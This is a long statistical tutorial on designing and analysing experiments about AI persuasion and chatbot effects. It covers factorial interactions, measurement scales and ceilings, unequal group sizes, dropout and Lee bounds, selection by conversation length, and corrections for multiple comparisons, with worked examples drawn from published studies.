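The researchers wanted to know how persuasive the best combination would be. The highest cell average would overestimate this, so they trained a machine-learning model to predict which combinations would work best, making predictions for each part of the data with a model trained on the other parts. The 500 conversations with the highest predictions had an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for all conversations.

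The estimate for personalisation also helps explain why smaller studies disagree. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. If the outcome has a standard deviation of 18 points after adjustment for starting attitudes, detecting a difference of 0.43 points with 80% power takes about 55,000 conversations. Unless their kind of personalisation works much better, most studies of personalisation will therefore find no significant effect, and those that find one will probably overestimate it.

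### Leaving interactions out

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of leaving out interactions, which assumes they are zero. Economists call a regression with all the interactions the long model and one without them the short model. *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments* (Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich, 2025) examined 27 factorial experiments from five leading economics journals, 19 of which used the short model. More than half of the published results lost their significance when the interactions were added.

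The two models answer different questions. In the debate example, the long model estimates AI's advantage without a profile, which is 4 points. The short model estimates an average over both versions:

short-model effect = effect without a profile + ½ × interaction = 4 + ½ × 4 = 6

The 6-point average is the effect to expect when half of all persuaders have profiles. If persuaders normally have none, it is too high.

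The mistake can also suggest an effect where there is none. Suppose AI has no advantage without a profile and a 4-point advantage with one. The main effect is the average of the two, 2 points. With 900 participants and a standard deviation of 25, the short model gives a significant result in about 22% of experiments. In those experiments, an analyst would be wrong to conclude that AI is more persuasive even without a profile.

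Testing the interaction first and dropping it only if it isn't significant hardly helps, because the test misses a 4-point interaction 78% of the time. The analyst would still draw a wrong conclusion about AI without a profile in about 20% of experiments.

However, a result that loses significance in the long model isn't necessarily false. The long model uses only half of the participants to estimate the effect without a profile, so the standard error rises from 1.7 to 2.4 points. A p-value of 0.02 would become about 0.10 even if the interaction were zero and the estimate stayed the same. Some of the economists' results may have lost significance for this reason alone.

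If researchers care mainly about what each treatment does alone, Muralidharan and colleagues recommend leaving the combined cell empty. In the debate example, 300 people would debate a human without a profile, 300 would debate a human with a profile, and 300 would debate an AI without a profile. The standard error for AI's advantage without a profile would fall from 2.4 points to 2.0. But researchers couldn't measure how persuasive an AI with a profile is, and that combination may worry regulators most.

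### Interactions that depend on the scale

Whether an interaction exists can depend on how researchers measure the outcome. Suppose a chatbot raises support for an unpopular policy from 10% to 20% and support for a divisive one from 50% to 69%. In percentage points, the second effect is almost twice as large. In odds (supporters per opponent), the effects are about the same, because the odds of support are multiplied by about 2.25 in both cases. If support for the divisive policy had risen only to 60%, there would be an interaction in odds but not in percentage points.

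Percentage points and odds are both valid scales. A campaign that wants votes should probably look at percentage points, while Salvi and colleagues reported odds because their statistical model uses them. Claims that AI is "more effective" with one group than another should name the scale. Only an interaction that reverses an effect, such as AI being more persuasive than humans with a profile and less persuasive without one, will appear on every scale that preserves the order of the outcomes.

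Scales with limits cause a similar problem. Lin and colleagues also asked Americans how likely they were to vote, from 0 to 100, and more than half answered 100 before the conversation. Among Trump supporters who started below 100, those who talked with the pro-Trump AI ended up 4.0 points more likely to vote than those who talked with the pro-Harris AI. Among those who started at 100, the difference was 0.8 points. For Harris supporters, the corresponding differences in favour of the pro-Harris AI were 5.2 and 0.5. People who started at 100 could not report a higher likelihood afterwards, so the ceiling alone could have produced most of this apparent interaction between persuasion and commitment.

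Splitting people by their starting score can also mislead. In Canada, Carney supporters who started below 100 became 5.4 points more likely to vote after talking with the pro-Carney AI, while those who started at 100 became 1.2 points less likely. We would expect changes in these directions even if the AI had no effect, because some people answer lower than usual at first and then return to their normal level, and people who start at 100 can only stay there or fall. Comparing the randomised groups avoids this problem. Among all Carney supporters, the pro-Carney AI raised the likelihood of voting by only 0.5 points (−1.8 to 2.7) in that comparison.

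A ceiling could also explain part, but not all, of why the effect on candidate preference was so much smaller in the US than in Canada or Poland. Many Americans started at one end of the scale, where they had room to move in only one direction. A committed Harris supporter, for example, can't move closer to Harris but can still move towards Trump. If persuasion is equally strong in both directions, the ceiling can at most halve the difference between the conditions, but the American effect was less than a third of the effect in either of the other countries. Lin and colleagues suggest that new facts had less influence on Americans because they had already heard a great deal about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris.

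Researchers can avoid some of these problems by their choice of topics and conditions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* used ten issues with moderate public support for its first conversations. In a smaller experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs, with 501 people in Massachusetts, Lin and colleagues pushed people only in directions where their views had room to move. Strong opponents talked with an AI that favoured legalisation and strong supporters with one that opposed it, though some in both groups had a control conversation instead. Everyone in between talked with an AI on one side or the other.

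This design leaves room for persuasion, but it makes the groups harder to compare. The effect was 14.8 points for strong opponents and 22.7 for people in the middle. The 22.7 points are the difference between the effects of two AIs arguing opposite sides, or about 11 points for each, so they don't show that people in the middle were easier to persuade.

### The case for factorial designs

Researchers still have good reason to study several factors in one experiment. In a balanced 2 × 2 design, every participant counts towards both main effects. With 900 people and a standard deviation of 25 points, each main effect has a standard error of 1.7. Two separate experiments with 450 people each would have standard errors of 2.4, and matching the factorial design's precision would take 1,800 people in total.

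*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* used this advantage to compare two ways of making open models more persuasive: training them on conversations that had changed people's minds, and having a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. Some models received one treatment, some both and some neither. Choosing among replies added 2.3 points, while the extra training added only 0.3 (p = 0.23).

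The interaction between the two methods was not significant (p = 0.56). Its standard error, inferred from the p-values, is about 0.4 points, so the methods probably don't strengthen or weaken each other by much more than 1 point. This null result is far more informative than the one for personalisation in Poland, where the interval was almost 9 points wide.

Researchers can also use a second factor to test whether a finding holds for more than one model or topic, even when the sample is too small to show how much the effect differs between them.

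In Canada, Lin and colleagues found effects of about 11.0 points with GPT, 10.6 with DeepSeek and 8.6 with Llama, each around four or five standard errors above zero. The difference between GPT and Llama was 2.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 points in GPT's favour to 3.7 in Llama's. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence that all three models can persuade voters, but little evidence about which is best. Detecting a true difference of 2.4 points between two of the models with 80% power would require roughly 13 times as many participants per model.

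## Unequal groups and dropout

The formulas for factorial experiments assume cells of equal size, but in practice some cells are often much smaller than others. Planned differences in size reduce precision but keep the comparison fair. If the groups became unequal because people left or never started a conversation after random assignment, the comparison may be biased, and recruiting more people won't correct it.

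### Unequal by design

For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people whose outcomes have the same standard deviation s:

standard error of the difference = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

In this formula, the standard error depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. Groups of 1,000 and 100 give the same standard error as two groups of 182, so the 1,100 participants give only as much precision as 364 split evenly. Even an unlimited number of people in the larger group would give no more precision than two groups of 200. The 36 people with the neutral chatbot and four with the warm one, mentioned at the start, give about the same precision as two groups of seven.

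Unequal groups can still be the best use of a budget. If one kind of conversation costs nine times as much as the other, researchers get the most precise comparison by running √9 = 3 cheap conversations for each expensive one. A budget that covers 180 of each kind also covers 450 cheap and 150 expensive conversations, which give the same precision as two groups of 225.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared the persuasiveness of AI and elite debaters, using 6,489 AI conversations and 1,030 debater conversations. Judging by the published pay rates, a debater conversation cost roughly £30, including the debater's time, bonus and paid preparation. The main cost of an AI conversation was about £3 for the participant. At these prices, a single comparison would be most precise for a given budget with about three AI conversations per debater conversation. The study used about six, which is reasonable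 because the same AI conversations were also compared with the other human groups. If the conversations were independent, the comparison would be about as precise as one with 1,780 conversations in each group.

### When the smaller group varies more

The ordinary t-test assumes that both groups have the same variance and pools them to estimate it. The larger group contributes most to this estimate. If the smaller group varies more, the pooled variance is too low for the group that causes most of the uncertainty. In large samples, the test in effect divides each group's variance by the other group's size:

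correct variance of the difference = s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂

variance used by the ordinary t-test ≈ s₁²/n₂ + s₂²/n₁

With 1,000 people in one group and 100 in the other, these formulas give the following error rates for a test at the 5% level:

| Standard deviation, large group | Standard deviation, small group | Correct standard error | Standard error in the ordinary t-test | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
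| 20 | 20 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 5% |
| 20 | 30 | 3.07 | 2.21 | 16% |
| 20 | 40 | 4.05 | 2.36 | 25% |
| 30 | 20 | 2.21 | 3.07 | 0.7% |

In the last row, the test is too cautious and will miss real effects. When the groups are of equal size, the two formulas give the same result, so unequal variances do little harm.

Welch's t-test uses the correct formula and adjusts the degrees of freedom, which keeps the false positive rate close to 5% in all four rows. It loses almost no power when the variances are equal, and in 2017 the psychologists Delacre, Lakens and Leys recommended it as the default. But it still has little power when one group is tiny. With groups of 36 and four people, and the participant averages from the first chatbot example, a difference would typically have to reach about 18 points to be significant.

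In a regression, heteroskedasticity-robust standard errors serve the same purpose by allowing the variance to differ between groups. Lin and colleagues used them throughout, including for the 99 strong opponents in their experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs. This subgroup had 50 people in one condition and 49 in the other, and the effect was 14.8 points (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 23.7).

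The interval is wide, but the comparison is fair. The researchers defined strong opponents as people whose answers before the conversation showed support below 20 out of 100, so the treatment could not affect who was in the subgroup.

### Three answers from one factorial table

Unequal cells cause a different problem in factorial designs, because "the effect of AI" no longer has a single obvious meaning. Take the debate example from the previous section, with the same averages but fewer profiles for the human persuaders:

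| Persuader | No profile | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 50 (300 people) | 52 (50 people) |
| AI | 54 (300 people) | 60 (250 people) |

AI's advantage is 4 points without a profile and 8 with one. Analysis of variance, the traditional method for factorial experiments, credits each factor with a share of the variation in the outcome, called its sum of squares. Statistical software offers three ways to calculate it, and with unequal cells each tests a different effect:

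| Sum of squares | What it compares | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Type I, persuader entered first | Everyone who debated an AI with everyone who debated a human | 6.4 |
| Type II | The 4 and the 8, weighted by how precisely the data estimate each | 4.9 |
| Type III | The 4 and the 8, weighted equally | 6.0 |

The Type I result depends on the order in which the analyst enters the factors. Entering the profile first makes AI's advantage 4.9, as in Type II. Entering the persuader first can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose AI and humans are equally persuasive, and a profile adds 6 points for both. The AI group would still average 1.9 points more, because 45% of its participants faced a persuader with a profile, compared with 14% in the human group.

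Choosing between Type II and Type III is harder. Type II is more precise. With a standard deviation of 25 points, its standard error is 1.8, compared with 2.2 for Type III. If the profile helps AI and humans equally, both estimate the same quantity, so Type II is better. If it doesn't, the Type II result depends on how many people happened to be in each cell, which is rarely of scientific interest. Type III estimates the same equally weighted average whatever the cell sizes, but that weighting is also arbitrary if most real persuaders have no profile.

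R's basic functions use Type I sums of squares by default, while SPSS uses Type III. Some programs calculate Type III correctly only if the analyst codes each factor as −1 and 1. If the factors are coded as 0 and 1, these programs may test the AI's advantage when there is no profile, which is 4 points.

When cells are nearly equal in size, the choice of weights hardly affects the average. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, for example, the Canadian cells held 113 to 140 people and the Polish cells 116 to 157. If cell sizes differ greatly, researchers should report the effect in each condition and state the weights used for any average.

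### Waiting for a human partner

None of these problems biases the assignment itself. It is more serious when participants drop out of one condition for reasons related to the outcome.

The platform Hackenburg and colleagues used assigned each participant to a human or an AI on arrival. An AI was always available, but a human persuader had to be free, so people assigned to humans were less likely to get a partner and waited longer when they did. The analysis leaves out sessions without a match.

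Whether this matters depends on why the match failed. If all the debaters were busy, the loss had nothing to do with the participant's character. But if impatient people gave up while waiting, the human group would end up more patient than the AI group, and patient people may be easier or harder to persuade. The researchers report that the lower matching rate did not change who was analysed, and that neither it nor the longer wait altered AI's advantage. This is reassuring, but comparing recorded characteristics can't rule out differences in unrecorded ones, such as patience.

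More people left after being matched. The share of participants without a final attitude or donation was 5.0%, 4.3%, 4.9% and 3.5% in the four experiments. Dropout differed significantly between conditions in the first two experiments (p = 0.023 and p < 0.001), with fewer people leaving the AI and control conversations, but not in the third and fourth (p = 0.99 and 0.53).

### How Lee bounds work

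Researchers can't know how participants who dropped out would have answered, but they can calculate how much the missing answers could affect the results. Hackenburg and colleagues did this using Lee bounds, a method named after the economist David Lee.

Suppose researchers assign 1,000 people to an AI and 1,000 to a human. In the AI group 970 people finish, compared with 940 in the human group, and the AI group's average is 4.6 points higher. Lee's method assumes that assignment affects dropout in only one direction, so anyone who would finish with a human would also finish with an AI. Under that assumption, about 940 of the 970 people who finished with the AI would have finished either way, and the other 30 stayed only because they got the AI. People like these 30 dropped out of the human group, so they have no counterparts among those who finished there.

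The analyst can't identify these 30 people, so they calculate the result for both extremes. If scores have a standard deviation of 18 points after adjustment for starting attitudes, removing the 30 highest scorers, the worst case for AI, lowers the AI group's average by 1.3 points. Removing the 30 lowest scorers instead raises it by 1.3. AI's advantage among people who would finish with either partner is therefore between 3.3 and 5.9 points, before allowing for sampling error.

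In the published study, the bounds on AI's advantage over humans stayed above zero. A rough calculation suggests this is plausible for the elite debaters in the first experiment. If 3% of people left the AI conversations, about 16% would have had to leave the debaters' conversations for the lower bound to reach zero. A difference in dropout that large would have produced a p-value far below 0.023.

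The published dropout rates count only people who had been matched. If a fifth of the people assigned to human partners had never been matched, and the bounds had included them, the trimming would have removed 6.3 points, more than AI's advantage over the debaters. Whether the comparison is fair therefore depends more on why matches failed than on the few people who left later.

The one-direction assumption can also fail. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds per reply, while AI replied almost at once but wrote 294 words on average. Some people may have left because they were tired of waiting for the debaters, and others because they were tired of reading the AI's replies. Without the assumption, the analyst has to consider every possible answer from everyone who left. If the averages in the example are 60 and 55.4 on a 100-point scale, AI's advantage could be anywhere from about 0 to 9 points.

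### Equal dropout can still be a problem

Lin and colleagues lost 6.1% of participants between the opening questions and the end of the US election experiment, about 10% in Canada and about 11% in Poland. They found no significant difference in dropout between conditions, but the US dropout rates could still differ by as much as about 2.5 percentage points between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups. Trimming that many people would reduce the 2.9-point effect by about 0.7 points if the scores are normally distributed, and by at most 1.7 points for any distribution, so the finding that AI persuades people would still hold.

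But equal dropout rates don't guarantee that the same kinds of people left. Committed Trump supporters might quit when the AI praises Harris, and committed Harris supporters when it praises Trump. If the rates matched, Lee's method would trim nobody, even though both groups had lost the people most likely to resist persuasion. Among those who finished, starting preferences did not differ significantly between the groups (the difference was 2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to 5.4). The analysis adjusts for these preferences, but it can't adjust for how willing each person was to listen to the other side.

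Knowing when people quit would help, since leaving after the AI's first argument suggests a reaction to it. A referee asked about this in the correspondence published with *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, and Rand replied that the platform had saved only complete conversations. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by letting people leave the chat without leaving the study, and by paying them to answer the final questions either way.

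Follow-up surveys usually lose more people. In the US experiment, 1,936 of the 2,306 participants (84%) answered again, on average 41 days later. Return rates were similar across conditions. About a third of the initial effect remained. As a check, Lin and colleagues gave the missing 16% their original scores, which assumes that the conversation had no lasting effect on them. This would lower the remaining share from a third to about 28% of the initial effect. The assumption is cautious but not the worst case, because some of the missing people could have turned against the candidate the AI supported.

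### Analysing only long conversations

Analysing only the participants who used the chatbot properly selects different people in each condition if the treatment affects how long people talk. Researchers sometimes do this because someone who typed two words hardly experienced the treatment.

Suppose warmth has no effect on trust. Half of all participants are trusting and score 60, and the other half are suspicious and score 40. Every trusting person talks for at least ten turns with either chatbot. Among suspicious people, 20% last that long with the neutral chatbot and 60% with the warm one. In conversations of ten turns or more:

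average with the neutral chatbot = (50 × 60 + 10 × 40)/60 = 56.7

average with the warm chatbot = (50 × 60 + 30 × 40)/80 = 52.5

The warm chatbot appears to reduce trust by 4.2 points only because it kept more suspicious people talking. In 2018 the political scientists Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres warned that this kind of selection is common in published experiments. They describe the same bias when analysts keep everyone but adjust for something the treatment may have changed, such as daily use in the earlier example.

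In the second persuasion experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations averaged 6.5 turns with the unrestricted AI and 4.7 with the coached debaters, so a rule requiring at least five turns would probably have excluded many more of the debaters' conversations. The researchers could better test whether conversation length explained the AI's success by comparing it with a version restricted to human speed and message length. That version lost the AI's advantage over the debaters, even though its conversations still averaged 6.4 turns. Because the platform assigned people to the two versions at random, this comparison doesn't require selecting or adjusting by conversation length.

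The safest analysis, called intention-to-treat, compares people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the chatbot. It estimates the effect of offering a chatbot, which is smaller than the effect of using one. If 60% of people accept the offer and the whole group's average trust rises by 3 points, the effect on those who accepted is 3/0.6 = 5 points, provided the control group had no chatbot and the offer alone changed nothing.

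### Travellers who chose to chat

Whether it is safe to analyse only users depends on when the treatment begins. Jirpongopas, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive or Neutral?*, tested an AI assistant on a commercial travel-planning site. They randomly assigned visitors to an enthusiastic assistant that used emojis, a neutral one, or one with no instructions about tone. Most visitors never used it:

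| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Visited the site | 5,212 |
| Created a profile | 1,774 |
| Generated an itinerary | 1,617 |
| Clicked "Ask AI" | 670 |
| Chatted, and entered the analysis | 282 |

The 282 users formed groups of 86, 105 and 91. Analysing only these users, 5% of all visitors, may be valid here. The tone instructions shaped the assistant's replies, so people probably did not encounter them before writing their first message. If so, tone could not affect who started chatting, and the three groups remain comparable. Including all 5,212 visitors would only have diluted the effect, because a 10-point difference in subscriptions among people who chatted would be about half a point among all visitors.

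This argument fails if the assistant greeted people in its assigned tone before they wrote, or if some had already used it before the experiment. Jirpongopas and colleagues don't list this selection among their limitations or report how many people in each group reached the earlier stages. If the site assigned visitors in equal proportions, chance would produce group sizes at least this uneven about 36% of the time. The sizes therefore give no sign of a problem, but they are only weak evidence against selection, because three groups of equal size can still contain different kinds of people.

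A simpler reason the results are fragile is that few users subscribed: 13 in the enthusiastic group (15%), 15 in the neutral group (14%) and 5 in the group without tone instructions (5%). One more subscriber in the last group would have raised the p-value for its comparison with the enthusiastic group from 0.042 to about 0.07. The paper also reports p = 0.024 for the tiny difference between the enthusiastic and neutral groups, but the confidence interval beside it implies a p-value of about 0.87.

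Selection is a greater concern in the analysis of what people wrote. Users of the enthusiastic assistant wrote prompts about 11 words longer than the others did, which Jirpongopas and colleagues interpret as greater engagement. Every prompt after the first comes from someone who chose to continue after seeing the assistant's tone, so the later prompts may come from different kinds of people in each group. First prompts come from everyone who chatted, and people probably wrote them before seeing any reply, so tone should not have affected their length. The median user wrote only two prompts, and first prompts make up 22% of the 1,301 in total. If first prompts were already longer in the enthusiastic group, at least part of the 11-word difference existed before the assistant replied.

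## Many outcomes and subgroups: when to correct for multiple comparisons

Researchers can test dozens of hypotheses in a single conversation experiment. In their US election study, Lin and colleagues measured candidate preference, likelihood of voting and vote choice, and surveyed people again a month later. They analysed Harris and Trump supporters separately for some outcomes and coded the transcripts for 27 persuasion strategies. Even when every analysis is sound, each extra test raises the chance of at least one false positive.

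If k tests are independent and none of the effects is real:

chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95^k

If researchers compare the warm and neutral chatbots on four outcomes, at three time points, in five subgroups, they run 60 tests. With no real effects, they should still expect three significant results, and they have a 95% chance of at least one.

Some multiple comparisons are easy to miss. Cramer, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden Multiplicity in Exploratory Multiway ANOVA*, note that an analysis of variance with three factors runs seven tests: three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction. The chance of at least one false positive is then about 30%, and it rises to 54% with four factors, which require 15 tests. They checked 819 articles published in six psychology journals in 2010. Almost half used this kind of analysis, and only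 about 1% of those corrected for the number of tests.

These percentages are somewhat too high when the tests are correlated, as they usually are when the same people answer several similar questions. For ten outcomes with pairwise correlations of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive is about 29%, compared with 40% for ten independent outcomes. The average number of false positives is the same in both cases, half of one per study, but with correlated outcomes they tend to occur together. Three related outcomes that all reach significance therefore support one another less than they seem to.

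### Three corrections and ten p-values

Suppose 4,000 people each have one conversation about one of ten topics. The researchers randomly assign the topic and the chatbot, so each topic has 200 people with the warm version and 200 with the neutral one. Trust has a standard deviation of 20 points, which gives the effect of warmth on each topic a standard error of 2 points. The table lists some invented results in order of their p-values, with the limit that each p-value has to meet under three corrections:

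| Topic | Effect of warmth | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 6.8 | 0.0007 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| Money | 5.6 | 0.0051 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| Family | 5.0 | 0.0124 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| Work | 4.6 | 0.0214 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| Diet | 4.5 | 0.0244 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| Travel | 4.0 | 0.0455 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
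| Law | 3.0 | 0.134 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| Sport | 1.6 | 0.424 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| History | −1.5 | 0.453 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| Politics | 0.4 | 0.841 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without any correction, six topics are significant.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result, here 0.005, as the significance threshold for each test. Only the p-value for health is below this threshold, and the p-value for money is slightly above it at 0.0051.

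Holm's method checks the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the first with 0.05/10, the second with 0.05/9, the third with 0.05/8 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The limit can rise because once health counts as a real effect, only nine tests are left that could produce a false positive. Money now passes, but family fails, and so does every outcome after it.

The Bonferroni and Holm methods both control the familywise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive in a family of tests. This holds no matter how the tests are correlated. Holm's method never gives fewer significant results than Bonferroni's, so the main reason to prefer Bonferroni is that it is simpler.

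The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false findings among the significant results. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets each one's limit at 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of tests. The analyst starts with the largest p-value and works down to the first that meets its limit, which here is diet (0.0244 against a limit of 0.025). Diet and every result with a smaller p-value are significant, including work, even though it misses its own limit.

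If warmth had no effect on any topic, we would expect 10 × 0.0244 = 0.244 p-values as small as diet's. We observe five, so an estimated 0.244/5, or 4.9%, of these five findings are false, just under the permitted 5%. This figure is called the q-value, or adjusted p-value, for diet. The method is valid for independent tests and for common kinds of positive correlation, but not for every pattern of correlation.

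The same data therefore give six significant findings without correction, five with Benjamini–Hochberg, two with Holm and one with Bonferroni. Cramer and colleagues give a more extreme example with p-values of 0.0195, 0.0288 and 0.0329, where all three are significant with Benjamini–Hochberg and none with Holm. They recommend publishing the results of every method when in doubt.

Strict corrections reduce power. A test with 80% power at the 5% level has about 50% power at the Bonferroni threshold for ten tests, and researchers would need about 70% more participants to get back to 80%.

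### Forty models and one referee

In the first round of the published correspondence about the paper by Lin and colleagues, an anonymous referee complained that the study explored several outcomes without clear predictions, and asked for a correction "to adjust the effect size". Rand, replying for the team, wrote that the US election experiment had two preregistered outcomes and the other experiments had one primary outcome each, all with an obvious expected direction. He also pointed out that corrections for multiple tests change p-values or their thresholds, not effect sizes, and cited a blog post by Lakens against unnecessary adjustment.

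The referee wasn't persuaded, because the supplement now had more than 40 outcome models and the referee read Lakens's argument as covering a study with one confirmatory hypothesis. The referee asked for FDR control or a hierarchical model, and predicted that the interaction between the AI's candidate and the focus on policy or personality would not remain significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

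This time Rand and his co-authors added q-values throughout the paper. One conclusion changed. A comparison between strong opponents and strong supporters of legalising psychedelics had p < 0.05 but q > 0.05, so they deleted a sentence that speculated about it. They also labelled everything they had not preregistered as post hoc, including the analyses of topics, persuasion strategies and the accuracy of the AI's claims. The referee then had no further concerns.

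Correcting for multiple comparisons would not overturn the main finding. The 2.9-point gap between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups is 6.6 standard errors from zero, and would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for a million tests. The count of 40 models also overstates the problem, because many were robustness checks, and the team had added some of the exploratory ones in response to this referee's first report.

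The referee had a point about the secondary results. In the psychedelics experiment, Lin and colleagues tested five related attitudes among strong opponents and strong supporters, ten tests in all. Four have p-values below 0.05. Two of these concern psychedelics and remain significant after each of the three corrections. The other two, about legalising drugs in general, have p-values of 0.042 and 0.043, and neither is significant after any of the corrections.

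The disputed interaction is less clear. Its p-value is 0.035, and a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the six relevant tests in its regression gives a q-value of 0.057, as the referee predicted. The published q-value is 0.022, smaller than the uncorrected p-value. Lin and colleagues used a more lenient method by Storey and Tibshirani, and apparently a larger family of tests. Benjamini–Hochberg allows for the possibility that none of the effects is real. Storey and Tibshirani's method uses the number of large p-values to estimate how many effects are absent, and counts only those as possible sources of false positives.

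Suppose a family has 40 tests, the method estimates that only eight have no real effect, and 18 p-values are 0.072 or less. We would expect 8 × 0.072 = 0.58 of those 18 by chance, so the q-value is 0.58/18 = 0.032. In the Polish experiment, Lin and colleagues describe an interaction with these same p- and q-values as significant, although its 95% confidence interval includes zero.

The arithmetic is valid, but a q-value describes a result together with all the stronger ones on the list. The false findings are most likely to be among the weakest, so the last result is less certain than its q-value suggests. Storey and Tibshirani also designed their method for genetic studies with thousands of tests, where it is much easier to estimate the share of tests with no real effect. A correction that readers asked for as a safeguard should not turn a nonsignificant result into a significant one. Requiring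 both p and q to be below 0.05 would prevent this.

### Which tests belong to the same family?

The corrections all depend on the number of tests, and statisticians disagree about which tests to count. For the ten topics, the answer depends on whose advice the analyst follows.

The strictest policy is to correct for every test in the paper. Suppose the researchers measured three other outcomes on each topic and found nothing. There are now 40 tests, Holm's first limit is 0.05/40 = 0.00125, and only health remains significant. With 100 tests, health would not be significant either, although the data about health would be the same. This policy prevents researchers from making a result significant by choosing a convenient family of tests afterwards. But it also makes each result harder to call significant when researchers measure more outcomes, which gives them a reason to split one study into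 several papers.

Others would correct only across tests that bear on the same claim. Lakens takes this view, as does Rubin (2024), who in *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* calls it a fallacy to use a family's error rate to judge an individual hypothesis. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) distinguishes the two error rates. If researchers will claim that warmth builds trust on at least one topic, a false positive on any of the ten tests would lead them to make that claim, and the error rate without correction is 40%. If they make a claim only about health and base it only on the health test, the error rate is 5%, however many other tests they run.

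On this view, the claim that warmth affects trust on at least one topic remains significant after correction, because the Bonferroni-adjusted p-value for health is 10 × 0.0007 = 0.007. Six separate claims, each about one topic, would also be acceptable without correction. The weakness of this view is that readers mostly hear about the significant results. If warmth affected trust on no topic, 40% of such studies could still publish a headline about an effect on one topic, even though each test has only a 5% error rate.

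*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of why narrow training can make language models misbehave more broadly, gives a useful rule for deciding which tests to correct together. It defines a family as the tests "among which one could have chosen a winner". If the researchers had picked health in advance, the test on health would be a family of one. If they would have been equally happy to report a result on money or diet, the tests on all ten topics belong to one family.

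Even a sensible definition of a family of tests leaves room for choice. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a benchmark for sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user), reports Holm corrections for three groupings of its tests. One interaction, with a p-value of 0.0059, is significant when the family includes only the primary hypotheses (threshold 0.0167), but not when it includes every comparison in the paper. The paper uses the narrower family because the wider one includes robustness checks and a repeat of an existing test. This is a good reason, and publishing all the groupings lets readers disagree. The choice would be even more convincing if the researchers had made it before seeing which corrections the result survived.

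The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that no adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons. He wrote that corrections guard against a world in which chance explains everything, and that they hide real effects as a result. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) makes a related distinction between the evidence in one dataset and the error rate of a procedure. It uses a well-known cartoon in which scientists test whether 20 colours of jelly bean cause acne, and only green is significant. A p-value of 0.003 for green would exceed the Bonferroni limit of 0.0025, even though testing the other colours does not change the data on green.

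Rothman's approach works well for the ten topics. If warmth had no effect, six or more significant results would occur by chance about three times in a million, so most of the six are probably real. But suppose the only significant topic had been work, with its p-value of 0.021. If warmth had no effect, ten tests would still produce at least one p-value that low 19% of the time. Readers could take this into account only if the researchers published the other nine results. Leaving p-values uncorrected is therefore defensible only when a paper reports every test, because a selection would mislead readers.

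### Shrinking the estimates instead

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, recommend changing the estimates instead of the thresholds by using a hierarchical (mixed-effects) model. This would pull the topics' estimates towards each other, as it did with the individual debaters' estimates. Rand was right that the usual corrections don't change effect sizes, but this method does.

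The ten estimates average 3.4 points and have a variance of 6.5. Sampling error alone would produce a variance of 2² = 4, so the true effects have an estimated variance of about 2.5. The model keeps this share of each topic's distance from the average:

share kept = true variance / (true variance + sampling variance) = 2.5/(2.5 + 4) = 0.38

shrunken estimate = 3.4 + 0.38 × (estimate − 3.4)

The estimate for health falls from 6.8 to 4.7 points, and the estimate for history rises from −1.5 to 1.5. The intervals also become narrower, because the model uses data from all ten topics to estimate each one. By this approximate calculation, the 95% intervals exclude zero for eight topics, though barely for one of them. The hierarchical model detects more effects than the uncorrected tests, but gives a smaller estimate of the largest one.

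The model becomes stricter when there is little to find. If we subtract 3.4 from each estimate, so that warmth has no effect on average, the estimate for history becomes −4.9, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.014. The model shrinks this estimate to −1.9, with an interval from about −4.5 to 0.7, and no topic shows a clear effect.

Fitting the model also raises the question of whether the effect differs between topics at all, which is easy to miss in a list of p-values. A test of whether all ten effects are equal gives a p-value of about 0.10. A paper reporting that warmth "works for health but not for sport" would have no good evidence for the difference, whichever correction it used.

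This approach is probably the most informative of the four for topics, AI models or subgroups of participants, because each gives a version of the same effect on the same scale. It suits a mixed set of outcomes less well, because there is no obvious reason to pull an effect on trust towards an effect on typing speed. Outcomes measured on the same people also have correlated errors, which the simple formula does not account for. The amount of shrinkage is also uncertain when there are only a few groups.

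### What researchers did in 2026

Recent studies of people and AI follow quite different policies on correcting for multiple comparisons. Hackenburg and colleagues treated each preregistered comparison as its own family and did not correct for the others. Correction would not have changed their main results. In the attitude experiments, the smallest advantage of unrestricted AI over any human group was 4.1 points, over the coached debaters. That difference is about five standard errors from zero and would remain significant after correction for tens of thousands of tests.

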